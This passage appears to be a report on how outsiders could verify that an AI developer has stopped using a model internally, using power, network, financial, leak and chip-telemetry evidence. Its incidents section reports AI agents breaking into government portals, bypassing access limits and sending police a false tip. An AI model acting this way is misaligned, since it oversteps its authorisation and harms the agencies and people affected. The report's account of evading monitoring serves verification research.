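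Steady electricity use after an order to stop using a model becomes evidence of disobedience when an obedient developer would have no legitimate use for the freed chips. A government could arrange this by also ordering the developer to keep the chips idle. If an obedient developer would then show steady use only 5% of the time, steady use would raise the probability of disobedience to about 95%. The same reasoning applies if the developer announces that it has shut the machines down. But an order to keep the chips idle would also block harmless uses, including serving customers.

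If the developer uses the chips for a training run instead, a facility meter might detect the change. The run would use 50 MW, more than a fifth of the site's power, and Kimpson and colleagues' detector found every simulated run of that relative size. A new rhythm in the site's power use soon after the deadline would suggest that the chips had been reassigned, but it wouldn't show that they had previously been running the restricted model.

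#### Timing and false signals

The time resolution of the data also matters. If the order takes effect halfway through the month, a 40 MW fall lowers the month's average by 20 MW, and a monthly bill can't show when the fall happened. Readings from a 15-minute meter could show that it came close to the deadline, which would make a change in customer demand a less likely explanation. Grid rules shouldn't make the timing much harder to see. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026), a draft from California's grid operator, would limit load changes to 20 MW a minute, averaged over ten minutes, so a site could still shed 40 MW in well under 15 minutes.

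A smaller fall is much harder to detect. Suppose the site's daily average varies by about 5 MW for unrelated reasons. The outsider could estimate the change to within about 2 MW by comparing the two weeks before the order with the two weeks after it, so a 6 MW fall should be visible. But if customer serving were also growing by 2% a week, it would add about 4 MW between the two periods and hide most of the fall. A government could reduce this problem by ordering several short pauses at random times, since demand growth would not follow the same schedule. That wouldn't help if other work filled the chips completely during each pause.

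Loads also fall for reasons unrelated to computing. ERCOT (2025), the Texas grid operator, identified 13 events between 2020 and 2023 in which large loads dropped sharply after a grid fault. Mughees and colleagues describe a July 2024 fault in Northern Virginia that led data centres to move about 1.5 GW to backup power, across some 25 to 30 substations. The chips can keep running on batteries, so a grid meter may show a steep fall while the developer's agents carry on working. An outsider could usually recognise this by checking for a grid fault at that moment and similar falls at neighbouring sites.

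A lasting fall with no such cause would still be evidence about only one site. The developer could have moved its internal work to another campus or to rented machines, where an extra 50 MW might look like ordinary growth. To rule this out, the outsider would need readings from every site the developer uses, and there could be hundreds of sites.

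## What network data could reveal

Accelerators constantly exchange data with each other, but much less data enters or leaves the building. An outsider who can monitor a cable learns how much data it carries, when, and between which places. This can help find a training run that several sites share. It helps much less with internal inference, because language models mostly take in and produce text, which takes up very little space.

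### Which traffic leaves the building

A large AI data centre has a back-end network that links its accelerators and a front-end network for other traffic. Each of the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 rack has its own 800-gigabit-per-second connection to other racks. That is 0.1 terabytes (TB) a second for each GPU and 7.2 TB a second for the rack. Links inside the rack can carry about 130 TB a second in total.

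The front-end network carries prompts, answers, training data, software and copies of models. A GB300 rack typically has 18 front-end network cards, each with two 200-gigabit ports, for a total of 0.9 TB a second. The older GB200 rack has half the back-end capacity, and some versions have twice as many front-end cards. The front end has between an eighth and a half of the back end's capacity, depending on the rack.

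Normally, only front-end traffic leaves the site. If 100,000 GPUs on one campus all used their back-end connections at full speed, they would move 10,000 TB a second, all of it within the campus. A training run also needs little outside data. Twenty trillion tokens of training text would take up about 40 TB, which a single 100-gigabit line could deliver in under an hour. Someone monitoring the campus's outside lines could therefore miss a frontier run.

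### One exchange and a million tokens

Software can store a token as a number from a list of perhaps 200,000, which takes about two bytes. A million tokens, the length of seven or eight novels, therefore take up about 2 MB, less than many phone photos.

Training moves far more data over the network than inference does. At every training step, the accelerators combine their corrections to the model, which takes one number per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters and 8-bit corrections, each exchange is 1 TB, as much data as 500 billion tokens of text.

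| Link | Capacity per second | Time for one exchange (1 TB) | Time for a million tokens (2 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end network of a GB300 rack | 7.2 TB | 0.14 seconds | Under a thousandth of a second |
| Front-end network of the same rack | 0.9 TB | 1.1 seconds | Under a thousandth of a second |
| A 100-gigabit line between cities | 12.5 GB | 80 seconds | Under a thousandth of a second |
| A rack with a limit of 10 MB a second | 10 MB | 28 hours | 0.2 seconds |

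These are minimum times for a simple case. Developers often use 16-bit corrections, which double the volume, and combining results usually requires sending data both ways. Even so, the back end can complete an exchange within the pause of about a third of a second in the earlier training example. Training over the front end alone would be slower but still possible.

The last row shows how limiting network speed could separate inference from training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving a group of, for example, 128 chips fast links to each other but very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text but not training corrections. At 10 MB a second, a rack could send 5 million tokens a second, about four times the output Nvidia lists for its newer Vera Rubin rack, but an ordinary training step would take more than a day. Such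 a limit would need the operator's consent and physical access to the site. It also wouldn't distinguish internal inference from customer serving, because both send text.

### Links between training sites

A developer that splits an ordinary run between two campuses and sends 1 TB each way every second needs 8 terabits a second of capacity between them, or eighty 100-gigabit lines. If each exchange has to finish within a third of a second so that the chips don't wait, the developer needs about three times as much. Distance matters less than capacity, because light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a campus 1,000 km away adds a delay of only about 5 milliseconds in each direction.

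Capacity on this scale can leave commercial and physical records. A developer may lease fibre from a telecoms company or apply for permits to dig a new route, and long routes need buildings for amplifiers along the way. An analyst who found unusually high-capacity links between several AI campuses would have reason to suspect that they work together. Microsoft disclosed such a link itself in November 2025, when it announced a dedicated network between its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could train models as one system.

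A covert project would be harder to spot from network data. One pair of modern fibres can carry tens of terabits a second, so the developer might need only a few strands in an existing cable. If it leases the bare strands and attaches its own equipment, the telecoms company knows the route but not how much data passes. Cloud companies also build high-capacity links to copy customers' files, keep backups and move training data. A lease is therefore evidence that two sites could share a training run, but somebody would need to measure the traffic to learn whether they do. Regular bursts in both directions, about once a second, would be much stronger evidence of a shared run.

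Low-communication training removes most of this signal too. By the earlier estimate, each copy of a trillion-parameter model would send about 27 GB every 30 steps. If each step takes one second, that averages about 7 gigabits a second, a small share of the capacity of one 100-gigabit line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives this as one reason to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. It also warns that inspectors may need to monitor fairly small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

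Links between sites can't reveal internal inference, because copies of a finished model work independently. A developer could run its agents in twenty cities without leasing extra fibre.

### How little internal inference sends

Anthropic's main internal platform has roughly 30,000 agents. If each wrote 20 tokens a second without stopping, together they would produce 600,000 tokens a second, or 1.2 MB a second, which many home internet connections could carry.

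The prompts are larger because they repeat the history of the task. If each agent sends 27,000 tokens (the average in Artificial Analysis's agent benchmark) every 20 seconds, the prompts come to about 81 MB a second, still less than 1% of a 100-gigabit line. At that rate, the 30,000 agents would take more than three hours to send as much data as one training exchange. A system that stores the history next to the model would send even less.

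Much internal inference traffic need not leave the data centre, because an agent's software can run there alongside the model, the code it edits and the tests it runs. Requests from engineers in an office do leave, but usually over a private line or an encrypted connection. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its size, its timing or the addresses at each end. An observer on that line would see a small amount of data mixed with file transfers and video calls.

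The largest transfer that internal inference requires is copying the model's parameters to each site that will run it. Sending 1 TB of parameters takes 80 seconds on a 100-gigabit-per-second line. The operator does this once per site for each new version and could easily hide it among backups.

Rollouts at a separate site would be easier to notice, because the training group has to keep sending that site updated parameters. Sending a full 1 TB copy every half hour would average about 4.4 gigabits a second. A telecoms company or an intelligence agency might infer from the regular bursts that the developer was doing reinforcement learning. The developer could shrink the bursts by sending only the changes to the parameters, or avoid them by running training and rollouts at the same site.

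*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a possible check that relies on inference needing the model's parameters. Monitoring inference is difficult because an inspector has to know about every copy of the model. If strong security kept the parameters from leaving one data centre, the inspector could limit the search to that site and watch it closely, but would still have to tell staff use from customer use.

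### What customer traffic could show

Customers mostly reach a model over the public internet, so telecoms companies and internet exchange operators carry their requests. In principle, an outsider could use this traffic to estimate the minimum compute spent on serving customers, which they need to set an upper limit on internal inference.

But the amount of data a site sends is a poor guide to how much computation it does. The 170 MW of inference on the earlier 200 MW site would fill about 800 Vera Rubin racks, which would produce some 950 million tokens a second at the speed Nvidia lists. At two bytes per token, that is about 15 gigabits a second, which one 100-gigabit line could carry easily. If the service instead sent each token in its own message, with labels that bring it to 200 bytes, the same output would need 1.5 terabits a second. An observer who doesn't know the format could misjudge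 the number of tokens by a factor of 100.

Hidden reasoning makes the estimate worse. Many models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the service may send the customer only the answer or a short summary. A 500-token answer could follow 200 tokens of reasoning or 20,000. The customer receives the same amount of text in both cases, but the model generates about 29 times as many tokens in the second.

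Images distort the figures in the other direction. A 3 MB photo takes as much space as 1.5 million tokens of text, but a model typically converts it into at most a few thousand tokens. An outsider would have to separate text from pictures, video and file uploads, all of them encrypted, to estimate computation from traffic volume with much accuracy. Some customers also reach a developer's models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, where their requests mix with that company's other traffic.

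A careful outsider could still calculate the minimum compute used to serve customers, since every token a customer receives takes some compute to produce. That minimum would probably be low, so the resulting upper limit on internal inference would be high.

The daily pattern of traffic may be more useful than its volume. A two-thirds drop in traffic overnight suggests a similar drop in customer serving, as long as the mix of requests stays the same. This would give an outsider the daily curve needed for an estimate from electricity data, although internal work at night would still distort that estimate.

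### Agents that act on outside websites

Internal inference leaves its clearest traces when an agent acts on another organisation's computer. Several such cases became public in 2026 and are direct evidence of internal use by a developer.

The best documented case took place in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, reports that an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending early on 19 June, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that its models accessed Australian government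 sites "during internal training and evaluation". Training rollouts and evaluations are both internal inference.

The portal's operator, Services Australia, did not identify the agent. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed the agency on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records.

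Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, in which models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around limits on data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to bypass a browsing tool's limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

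In one internal test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police received the tip, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the system had flagged it as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. Haiku 4.5 is a public model, so a customer could have given it the same task, but Anthropic's own records showed that the tip came from an internal test.

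#### Finding the traces without the developer's help

Outside researchers have found some traces on their own. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that inspects web addresses for users. They found about 30,000 scans from between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents, with stronger evidence from 6 March 2026. In three cases, the agents had tried to break into websites while looking for ordinary data.

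They compared targets, tactics and timing, and linked two of those attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. The attribution depends heavily on that confirmation, because customers run agents too. Without it, the scans would have shown only that somebody's agents were active, not that a developer was using them internally.

The public records also seem to be incomplete. The researchers found attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare from 20 and 21 June, but according to Information Age, the agent had tried that institute shortly before it entered the Medicare portal on 19 June. The scans therefore probably don't include that earlier attempt.

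A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) reported similar activity, this time using a Portuguese web archive as well. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported another large set of scans, which may overlap with the first. Several of these findings came from records that anyone could search, so a patient outsider with no special access can establish that agents were active on particular dates.

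#### Why the traces don't measure internal use

A large number of traces can come from very little computation. If each of the 30,000 scans took an agent 10,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million tokens, which one Vera Rubin rack would produce in about four minutes at Nvidia's listed speed.

Estimating total use from traces would require knowing how often an internal run leaves one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a rare indication. After discovering that models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models had done. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe.

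Anthropic found four serious incidents, one for every 120 million transcripts it searched. An outsider who saw all four and guessed a rate of one in a million would have estimated 4 million transcripts, less than 1% of the number Anthropic searched. Only the developer has the records to calculate the true rate, and its own search can miss cases. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and left out a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident.

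The rate also changes when the developer changes its precautions. All four incidents happened because a misconfiguration connected a supposedly isolated test to the open internet. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic has now cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The traces such incidents leave should therefore become rarer, even if the company runs more evaluations.

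If a government had ordered a developer to stop using a model internally, a dated trace of one action after the deadline would be enough to show a violation, provided there was proof that the restricted model took the action for the developer. Finding no trace for months would be weak evidence of compliance, because an agent with no internet access can work all day without touching anyone else's computer.

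## What purchases, accounts and company statements could reveal

Developers' payments for chips leave records with suppliers, lenders and securities regulators. An outsider can use those records to estimate a developer's total capacity, and use its sales to estimate roughly how much of that capacity serves customers. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives an estimate of the capacity the developer uses for all its own work.

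Most of the available records bear on capacity. Only a few bear on purpose, and those mostly concern customers.

| Record | Does it show capacity? | Does it show purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and shipments | Yes, once the chips are installed | No |
| Cloud contracts and leases | Yes, but in dollars and mostly for later years | No |
| Hardware built only for inference | Part of it | Inference, but not for whom |
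| Ordinary processors for agents | No | A weak sign of agent work |
| Securities filings | Spending, from which an outsider can estimate chips | Research versus customers, as the company estimates it |
| Revenue | No | Customer serving, roughly |
| Token volumes | No | Customer serving, more closely, if the developer publishes them |

### Chips, leases and contracts

The most detailed public accounts of a frontier developer so far are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, before its first public sale of shares. Anthropic added third-quarter results on November 2. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the purchase commitments and leases Anthropic had signed by then came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing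 and spread over about two decades.

Even this total depends on what the reader counts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 to 175 billion in expected computing payments that the total excludes. For the October version, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave $542 to 567 billion, while *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gave about $800 billion, probably because Parekh included equipment leases that Forlini listed separately.

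These sums are also mostly for chips that aren't running yet. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the company doesn't disclose how much of that capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use.

Estimating how many chips a company's spending buys adds more uncertainty. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), which cites SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic's announcement put the capacity at over 220,000 GPUs drawing over 300 MW, which works out to about $5,700 a month and 1.4 kW per GPU. Anthropic's computing costs were 58% of its third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), or about $9.8 billion. That would rent about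 580,000 GPUs for the quarter at SpaceX's price.

Estimating the number of GPUs from electricity gives a much higher figure. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, used Anthropic's announced deals to estimate that the company had 2 GW of computing at the start of 2026 and would have over 30 GW by the end of the decade. At 1.4 kW each, 2 GW would power over 1.4 million GPUs, about two and a half times the estimate from spending, even though the spending estimate is for a later date.

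The estimated price per GPU may be too high, because SpaceX's contract covers two sites and the GPU count may cover only one. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, whose prices and power needs differ from those of Nvidia's GPUs. Some of the 2 GW may not have been running in January, and 22V Research warns that its timing could be imprecise.

Prices also vary with contract length. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its computing bill, on short-term commitments that cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones. Strauss and O'Reilly report that its total computing costs rose 77% from the second quarter. If short-term chips cost twice as much and Anthropic bought none in the second quarter, its capacity would have grown by only about 31%.

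Suppliers know how many chips they provide, but little of that information reaches the public. capefearadvisors notes that Google and Amazon, which have the two largest deals with Anthropic, include them only in larger totals in their filings, while SpaceX lists its smaller deal separately. Anthropic warned investors that suppliers who also compete with it could "gain insight" into its computing needs. But no single supplier sees all of Anthropic's work. Forlini describes software that lets Anthropic move workloads among four kinds of chips at several cloud companies, so a job that disappears from one supplier's machines may have moved to another's.

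A government with enough authority could count the chips directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. It proposes recording chips when factories make them or inspectors first find them, then checking that they stay where their owners declared them. This would greatly improve estimates of capacity, but inspectors still wouldn't know whose requests the chips were answering, even if they could locate every chip.

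### Hardware that suits one kind of work

An order for specialised hardware can indicate what a developer plans to do. Some chips are designed for inference and connect too slowly to other chips to be much use for a large training run, so a developer that bought many of them would evidently be expecting a lot of inference. But the same chips could serve its customers or its staff, and the developer could change the split between them after delivery.

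*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends starting work early on chips that can run only inference, so that inspectors could rule out training at sites that use them. These chips would do little to help enforce a limit on internal inference, because they are built to run inference.

Ordinary processors (CPUs) may be a better clue. A coding agent runs the programs it writes, and those programs usually need CPUs rather than accelerators. Customers' agents often run them on the customers' own computers, but the developer has to supply the machines when its staff use an agent or when it generates rollouts for reinforcement learning. An unusually large order for CPUs could therefore suggest heavy internal use.

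But developers also sell agents that run in the cloud, which need the same CPUs, and internal agents may not need many. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform needed two processor cores, they would need 60,000 cores, or about 470 processors with 128 cores each. A developer could rent that many from a large cloud company without outsiders noticing. Rollouts could need many more, but an outsider couldn't tell from the order whether it was for rollouts, internal agents or customers' agents.

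### From revenue to chips

Developers sell most of their inference by the token or by subscription, so an outsider can try to work back from their sales to the chips that serve customers:

accelerators serving customers = revenue × serving cost per dollar of revenue ÷ cost per accelerator

The three inputs (revenue, cost per accelerator and serving cost per dollar of revenue) must cover the same period. Revenue is often public, and rental prices give a rough cost per accelerator. Outsiders have usually had to guess the serving cost per dollar of revenue. The ratio of total computing costs to revenue is easier to find but is a poor substitute.

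Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 but $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. The ratio then rose to $0.58 in the third quarter. An outsider who assumed it had stayed at $0.48 would have estimated third-quarter computing spending at $8.1 billion, about 17% too low. The ratio includes training and research, so anyone using it to estimate the cost of serving customers would get a figure that is much too high.

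Downing's reporting gives a better figure. Less than a third of the $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 reportedly went to serving customers. Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so serving cost less than about 18 cents per dollar of sales. The one-third share is Anthropic's own estimate, and it may not hold for another developer or even for Anthropic a few months later.

#### What counts as revenue

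Reported revenue can also change without any change in sales if a developer changes how it counts sales through cloud partners. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) describes gross counting, which includes everything a customer pays a cloud partner for the model, and net counting, which includes only the part that reaches the developer. Anthropic counts gross, so its revenue looks larger than that of a competitor with the same sales that counts net.

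Suppose a developer's annual revenue is $70 billion counted gross and $50 billion counted net. An outsider might estimate from the gross figure that the developer uses 500,000 accelerators to serve customers. Using the net figure instead would lower that estimate to about 357,000 and add the other 143,000 to the estimate for internal use. This would look like a large shift toward internal work even though the developer had changed nothing.

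If the model runs on the developer's chips, the gross figure may give a closer idea of the computing work involved than the lower figure, because customers who buy through a partner still use tokens. If the partner runs the model on its own chips, an outsider should leave those sales out of the calculation. The choice matters for Anthropic too, because more than 40% of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it doesn't publish how much it earns through each.

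#### Counting tokens instead

Token volumes would avoid the problem of partner sales, but Anthropic didn't include them in its filing. Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to require them, along with revenue and cost per token. They compare this with the rules for oil and gas producers, which already have to report their output, average price and average production cost using common definitions.

An outsider would still need to know which chips produced the tokens. In the agent benchmark described earlier, Nvidia's GB300 supported about 24 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. The computation needed per token also varies, because a model can reuse stored results for text it has already processed. A published total that included this reused text could make customer serving appear to use much more computation than it did.

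### Subtracting what is known

With estimates of capacity and customer serving, an outsider can calculate what is left. This residual estimate starts with total capacity, subtracts the accelerators serving customers, and then subtracts any known training:

remainder = total capacity − customer serving − known training

Suppose an outsider estimates that a developer has 1,000,000 accelerators, give or take 100,000, and that 500,000 of them serve customers, give or take 150,000. Before subtracting training, the remainder is 500,000. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the error in the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares:

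√(100,000² + 150,000²) ≈ 180,000

So the remainder is 500,000 ± 180,000, an error of 36%, compared with the outsider's initial errors of 10% in capacity and 30% in customer serving. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% range is about 150,000 to 850,000.

The errors may well be related. An outsider who overestimates the price of an accelerator and uses that price in both calculations will underestimate both capacity and customer serving. The two errors then partly cancel, and the remainder could be off by as little as 50,000. If the errors go in opposite directions, the remainder could be off by as much as 250,000.

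Internal use is harder to estimate when customers use most of a developer's accelerators. If customers used 800,000, with the same 30% error, the remainder would be 200,000 ± 260,000. The outsider couldn't rule out that the developer kept almost nothing for itself.

Subtracting known training runs changes the remainder little. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 13,000 accelerators working for three months. Subtracting it lowers the remainder from 500,000 accelerators to 487,000 and hardly changes the error. Internal inference is still mixed with smaller experiments, rollouts, idle chips and training runs the outsider doesn't know about.

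Anthropic's 30,000 agents would account for very little of it. The earlier estimate of 0.5 to 11.5 MW corresponds to roughly 500 to 11,500 accelerators at 1 kW each, and even 11,500 is about a sixteenth of the error in the remainder.

Repeating the estimate every quarter would make changes easier to detect, because a constant error would cancel out. But if a government ordered the developer to stop using its newest model internally, and the developer gave the freed chips to its researchers for experiments, the remainder would stay the same, since it includes both uses. It would fall only if the developer used the chips for customers and the outsider could see the extra sales.

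### How much internal use the filing suggests

Anthropic published one figure specifically about internal inference. According to Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, the company told investors that its monthly internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, it first exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock compensation. Neely stresses that the figure is not a cost, because Anthropic doesn't pay list prices for its own model.

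It can still give a rough idea of scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of the year, or about $525 million a month. The figure would probably be lower without stock compensation, so suppose internal use in April was worth $300 million.

The value of internal use in September depends on when the growth happened. Growing 250-fold in eight months means doubling about once a month. At a steady rate, internal use would have reached about $9.6 billion in September, more than the $5.7 billion a month that Anthropic earned from customers in the third quarter. If nearly all the growth came before May, the September figure could have been close to $300 million.

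At no more than 18 cents of computing per dollar, those values correspond to at most about $54 million or $1.7 billion a month. Anthropic's whole computing bill averaged about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, so internal use could have been either less than 2% or about half of it. The low end fits better with the 30,000 agents, because $54 million would rent about 9,500 GPUs at SpaceX's price, which is within the range estimated from the benchmark. Anthropic's figure may also cover internal work outside that platform, which would raise the estimate. An outsider who knew the actual dollar value for one month could narrow this range a lot.

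### Code, plans and warnings

Anthropic also reported in October that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and SnipVote's *Anthropic's internal AI use, at retail prices, now exceeds its employee pay* (2026) repeats the figure. Together with the earlier estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, this is good evidence that internal use is routine, but it gives little indication of how much computing that use takes.

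Finished code contains few tokens. If 2,000 engineers each contributed 5,000 lines a day at ten tokens a line, the total would be 100 million tokens, which one Nvidia Vera Rubin rack could generate in under a minute and a half at the speed Nvidia lists. Most of the computing goes into reading files, testing changes and discarding failed attempts, which the share of finished code written by AI doesn't measure. That share is also close to its maximum, so Anthropic could use ten times as much inference next year with little change in the figure.

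In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company warns it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Rijo reported that in the November amendment, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

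US law makes a company liable for false statements in these documents, so they deserve more weight than a blog post. But companies have a reason to include every warning they can think of, since an omitted risk can lead to a lawsuit. A company that sells coding agents also benefits from showing investors how much it relies on those agents.

### What a stop would change

If a developer stopped using its own models, its products would eventually improve more slowly. Customers would notice only after a delay, because the developer would still have finished models and features to release. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A missing release would therefore hurt Anthropic's sales fairly quickly, but outsiders would still have to wait for the gap in releases to appear.

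Release dates are also weak evidence of a cause. A developer might release a model late because of a safety problem, a shortage of chips or a failed training run. It might also put more people on the project after a stop and still release on time. If an outsider normally saw a release every two months, one missed date could have many explanations, and waiting for a second would take another two months.

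Anthropic's spending on long-term contracts would hardly change after a stop, since it commits to them more than a year ahead. It could cut short-term rentals within a quarter, and a sharp fall from the $5.0 billion it spent in the third quarter would be consistent with a stop. A slowdown in customer demand, or the arrival of cheaper chips that Anthropic had ordered earlier, would have the same effect.

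The list-price value of internal use is the only published figure that would change directly if internal use stopped. Neely points out that metered usage "can be dialled back in an afternoon", so a monthly series should show a real stop clearly. Anthropic has published only a growth ratio and a comparison with staff costs. Even if it published monthly values, readers would still rely on the company's own records to learn whether it had complied.

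Under securities law, a company that has told investors its future depends on using AI to improve AI would probably have to disclose a government order that prevented this, unless the government required secrecy. The disclosure would give outsiders a date to check against other records. A breach would be harder to find, because a company secretly ignoring the order would have a strong incentive to file the same statement as one that obeyed.

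### Staff and leaks

Employees can often tell internal use from customer use without measuring anything. If an engineer's coding agent stops working, the engineer and their colleagues know at once. The public has already learned about internal models from leaks, most notably through the Axios article on unreleased models described earlier.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents and can check many kinds of claim. An interviewer could ask randomly chosen staff which model they used last week, and whether anyone had asked them to use a different account. Power readings and purchase orders would not show many of the things these answers could reveal.

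The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows of a breach has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance of at least one report that year is about 10%. If a hundred know, it is about 63%, and if a thousand know, a report is almost certain. A developer with about 5,300 employees, as Anthropic had in September, would find it hard to keep secret that thousands of its engineers were using a banned model.

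People's decisions about whether to report a breach are rarely independent, though. Colleagues may all fear the same punishment or all think the rule is a mistake. Employees who own shares could lose money if a breach became public, and those in a state project could go to prison for talking. A developer could also restrict the work to a small team, or have agents start other agents so that few people see the requests.

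An honest employee may know that coding agents are still running but not which model they use, or may say the agents have stopped without knowing about another team's experiments. A leaked screenshot or internal message can establish a single use on a particular date, if a journalist or regulator can authenticate it. That could be enough to prove a breach of a ban on any use, but an investigator would still need the logs to show that a company had exceeded a limit on the amount of use.

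## What checks inside the data centre would add

An inspector inside a data centre can measure single chips, copy the traffic between servers, re-run samples of the work and read the developer's logs. These checks could show whether a chip is training or running inference and which model it is running, which outside measurements mostly don't show. To tell whether a request came from staff or a customer, the inspector would also need the developer's account records and some way of testing them.

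### Sensors on single chips

Kimpson and colleagues designed a facility meter that has to detect training from the combined load of a whole site. Three studies from 2026 instead measured at the chip, where other equipment doesn't blur the signal.

Nvidia's GPUs already report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, distinguished training from the other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others.

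The readings contain no parameters, code or training data, so developers might be fairly willing to share them. But a developer that owns its machines controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume the chips contain hardware that stops the owner from altering the readings. A cloud host needs this hardware less, because its tenants control only their own programs.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip, so they didn't have to rely on its software. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's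 parameters, which doesn't happen during inference. An operator can't fake the probe's reading in software, but inspectors would need physical access and probably a constant presence on site.

Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. It used 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200, and the permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings of declared inference, interrupted by 188 episodes of training that lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. It found all 188, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8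 hours of permitted work.

This detector depends heavily on the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of that recording, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which any inspector would notice. A subtler mistake made the detector raise no alarms, so it missed all 188 episodes. An operator who corrupted the recording could cause the same failure. Inspectors can guard against this by running some training of their own to see whether the alarm goes off, though Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

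| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nine readings from the chip, once a second | Supply current, 10 million times a second | Supply current, about 200,000 times a second |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia GPU models | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 23.4 hours |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
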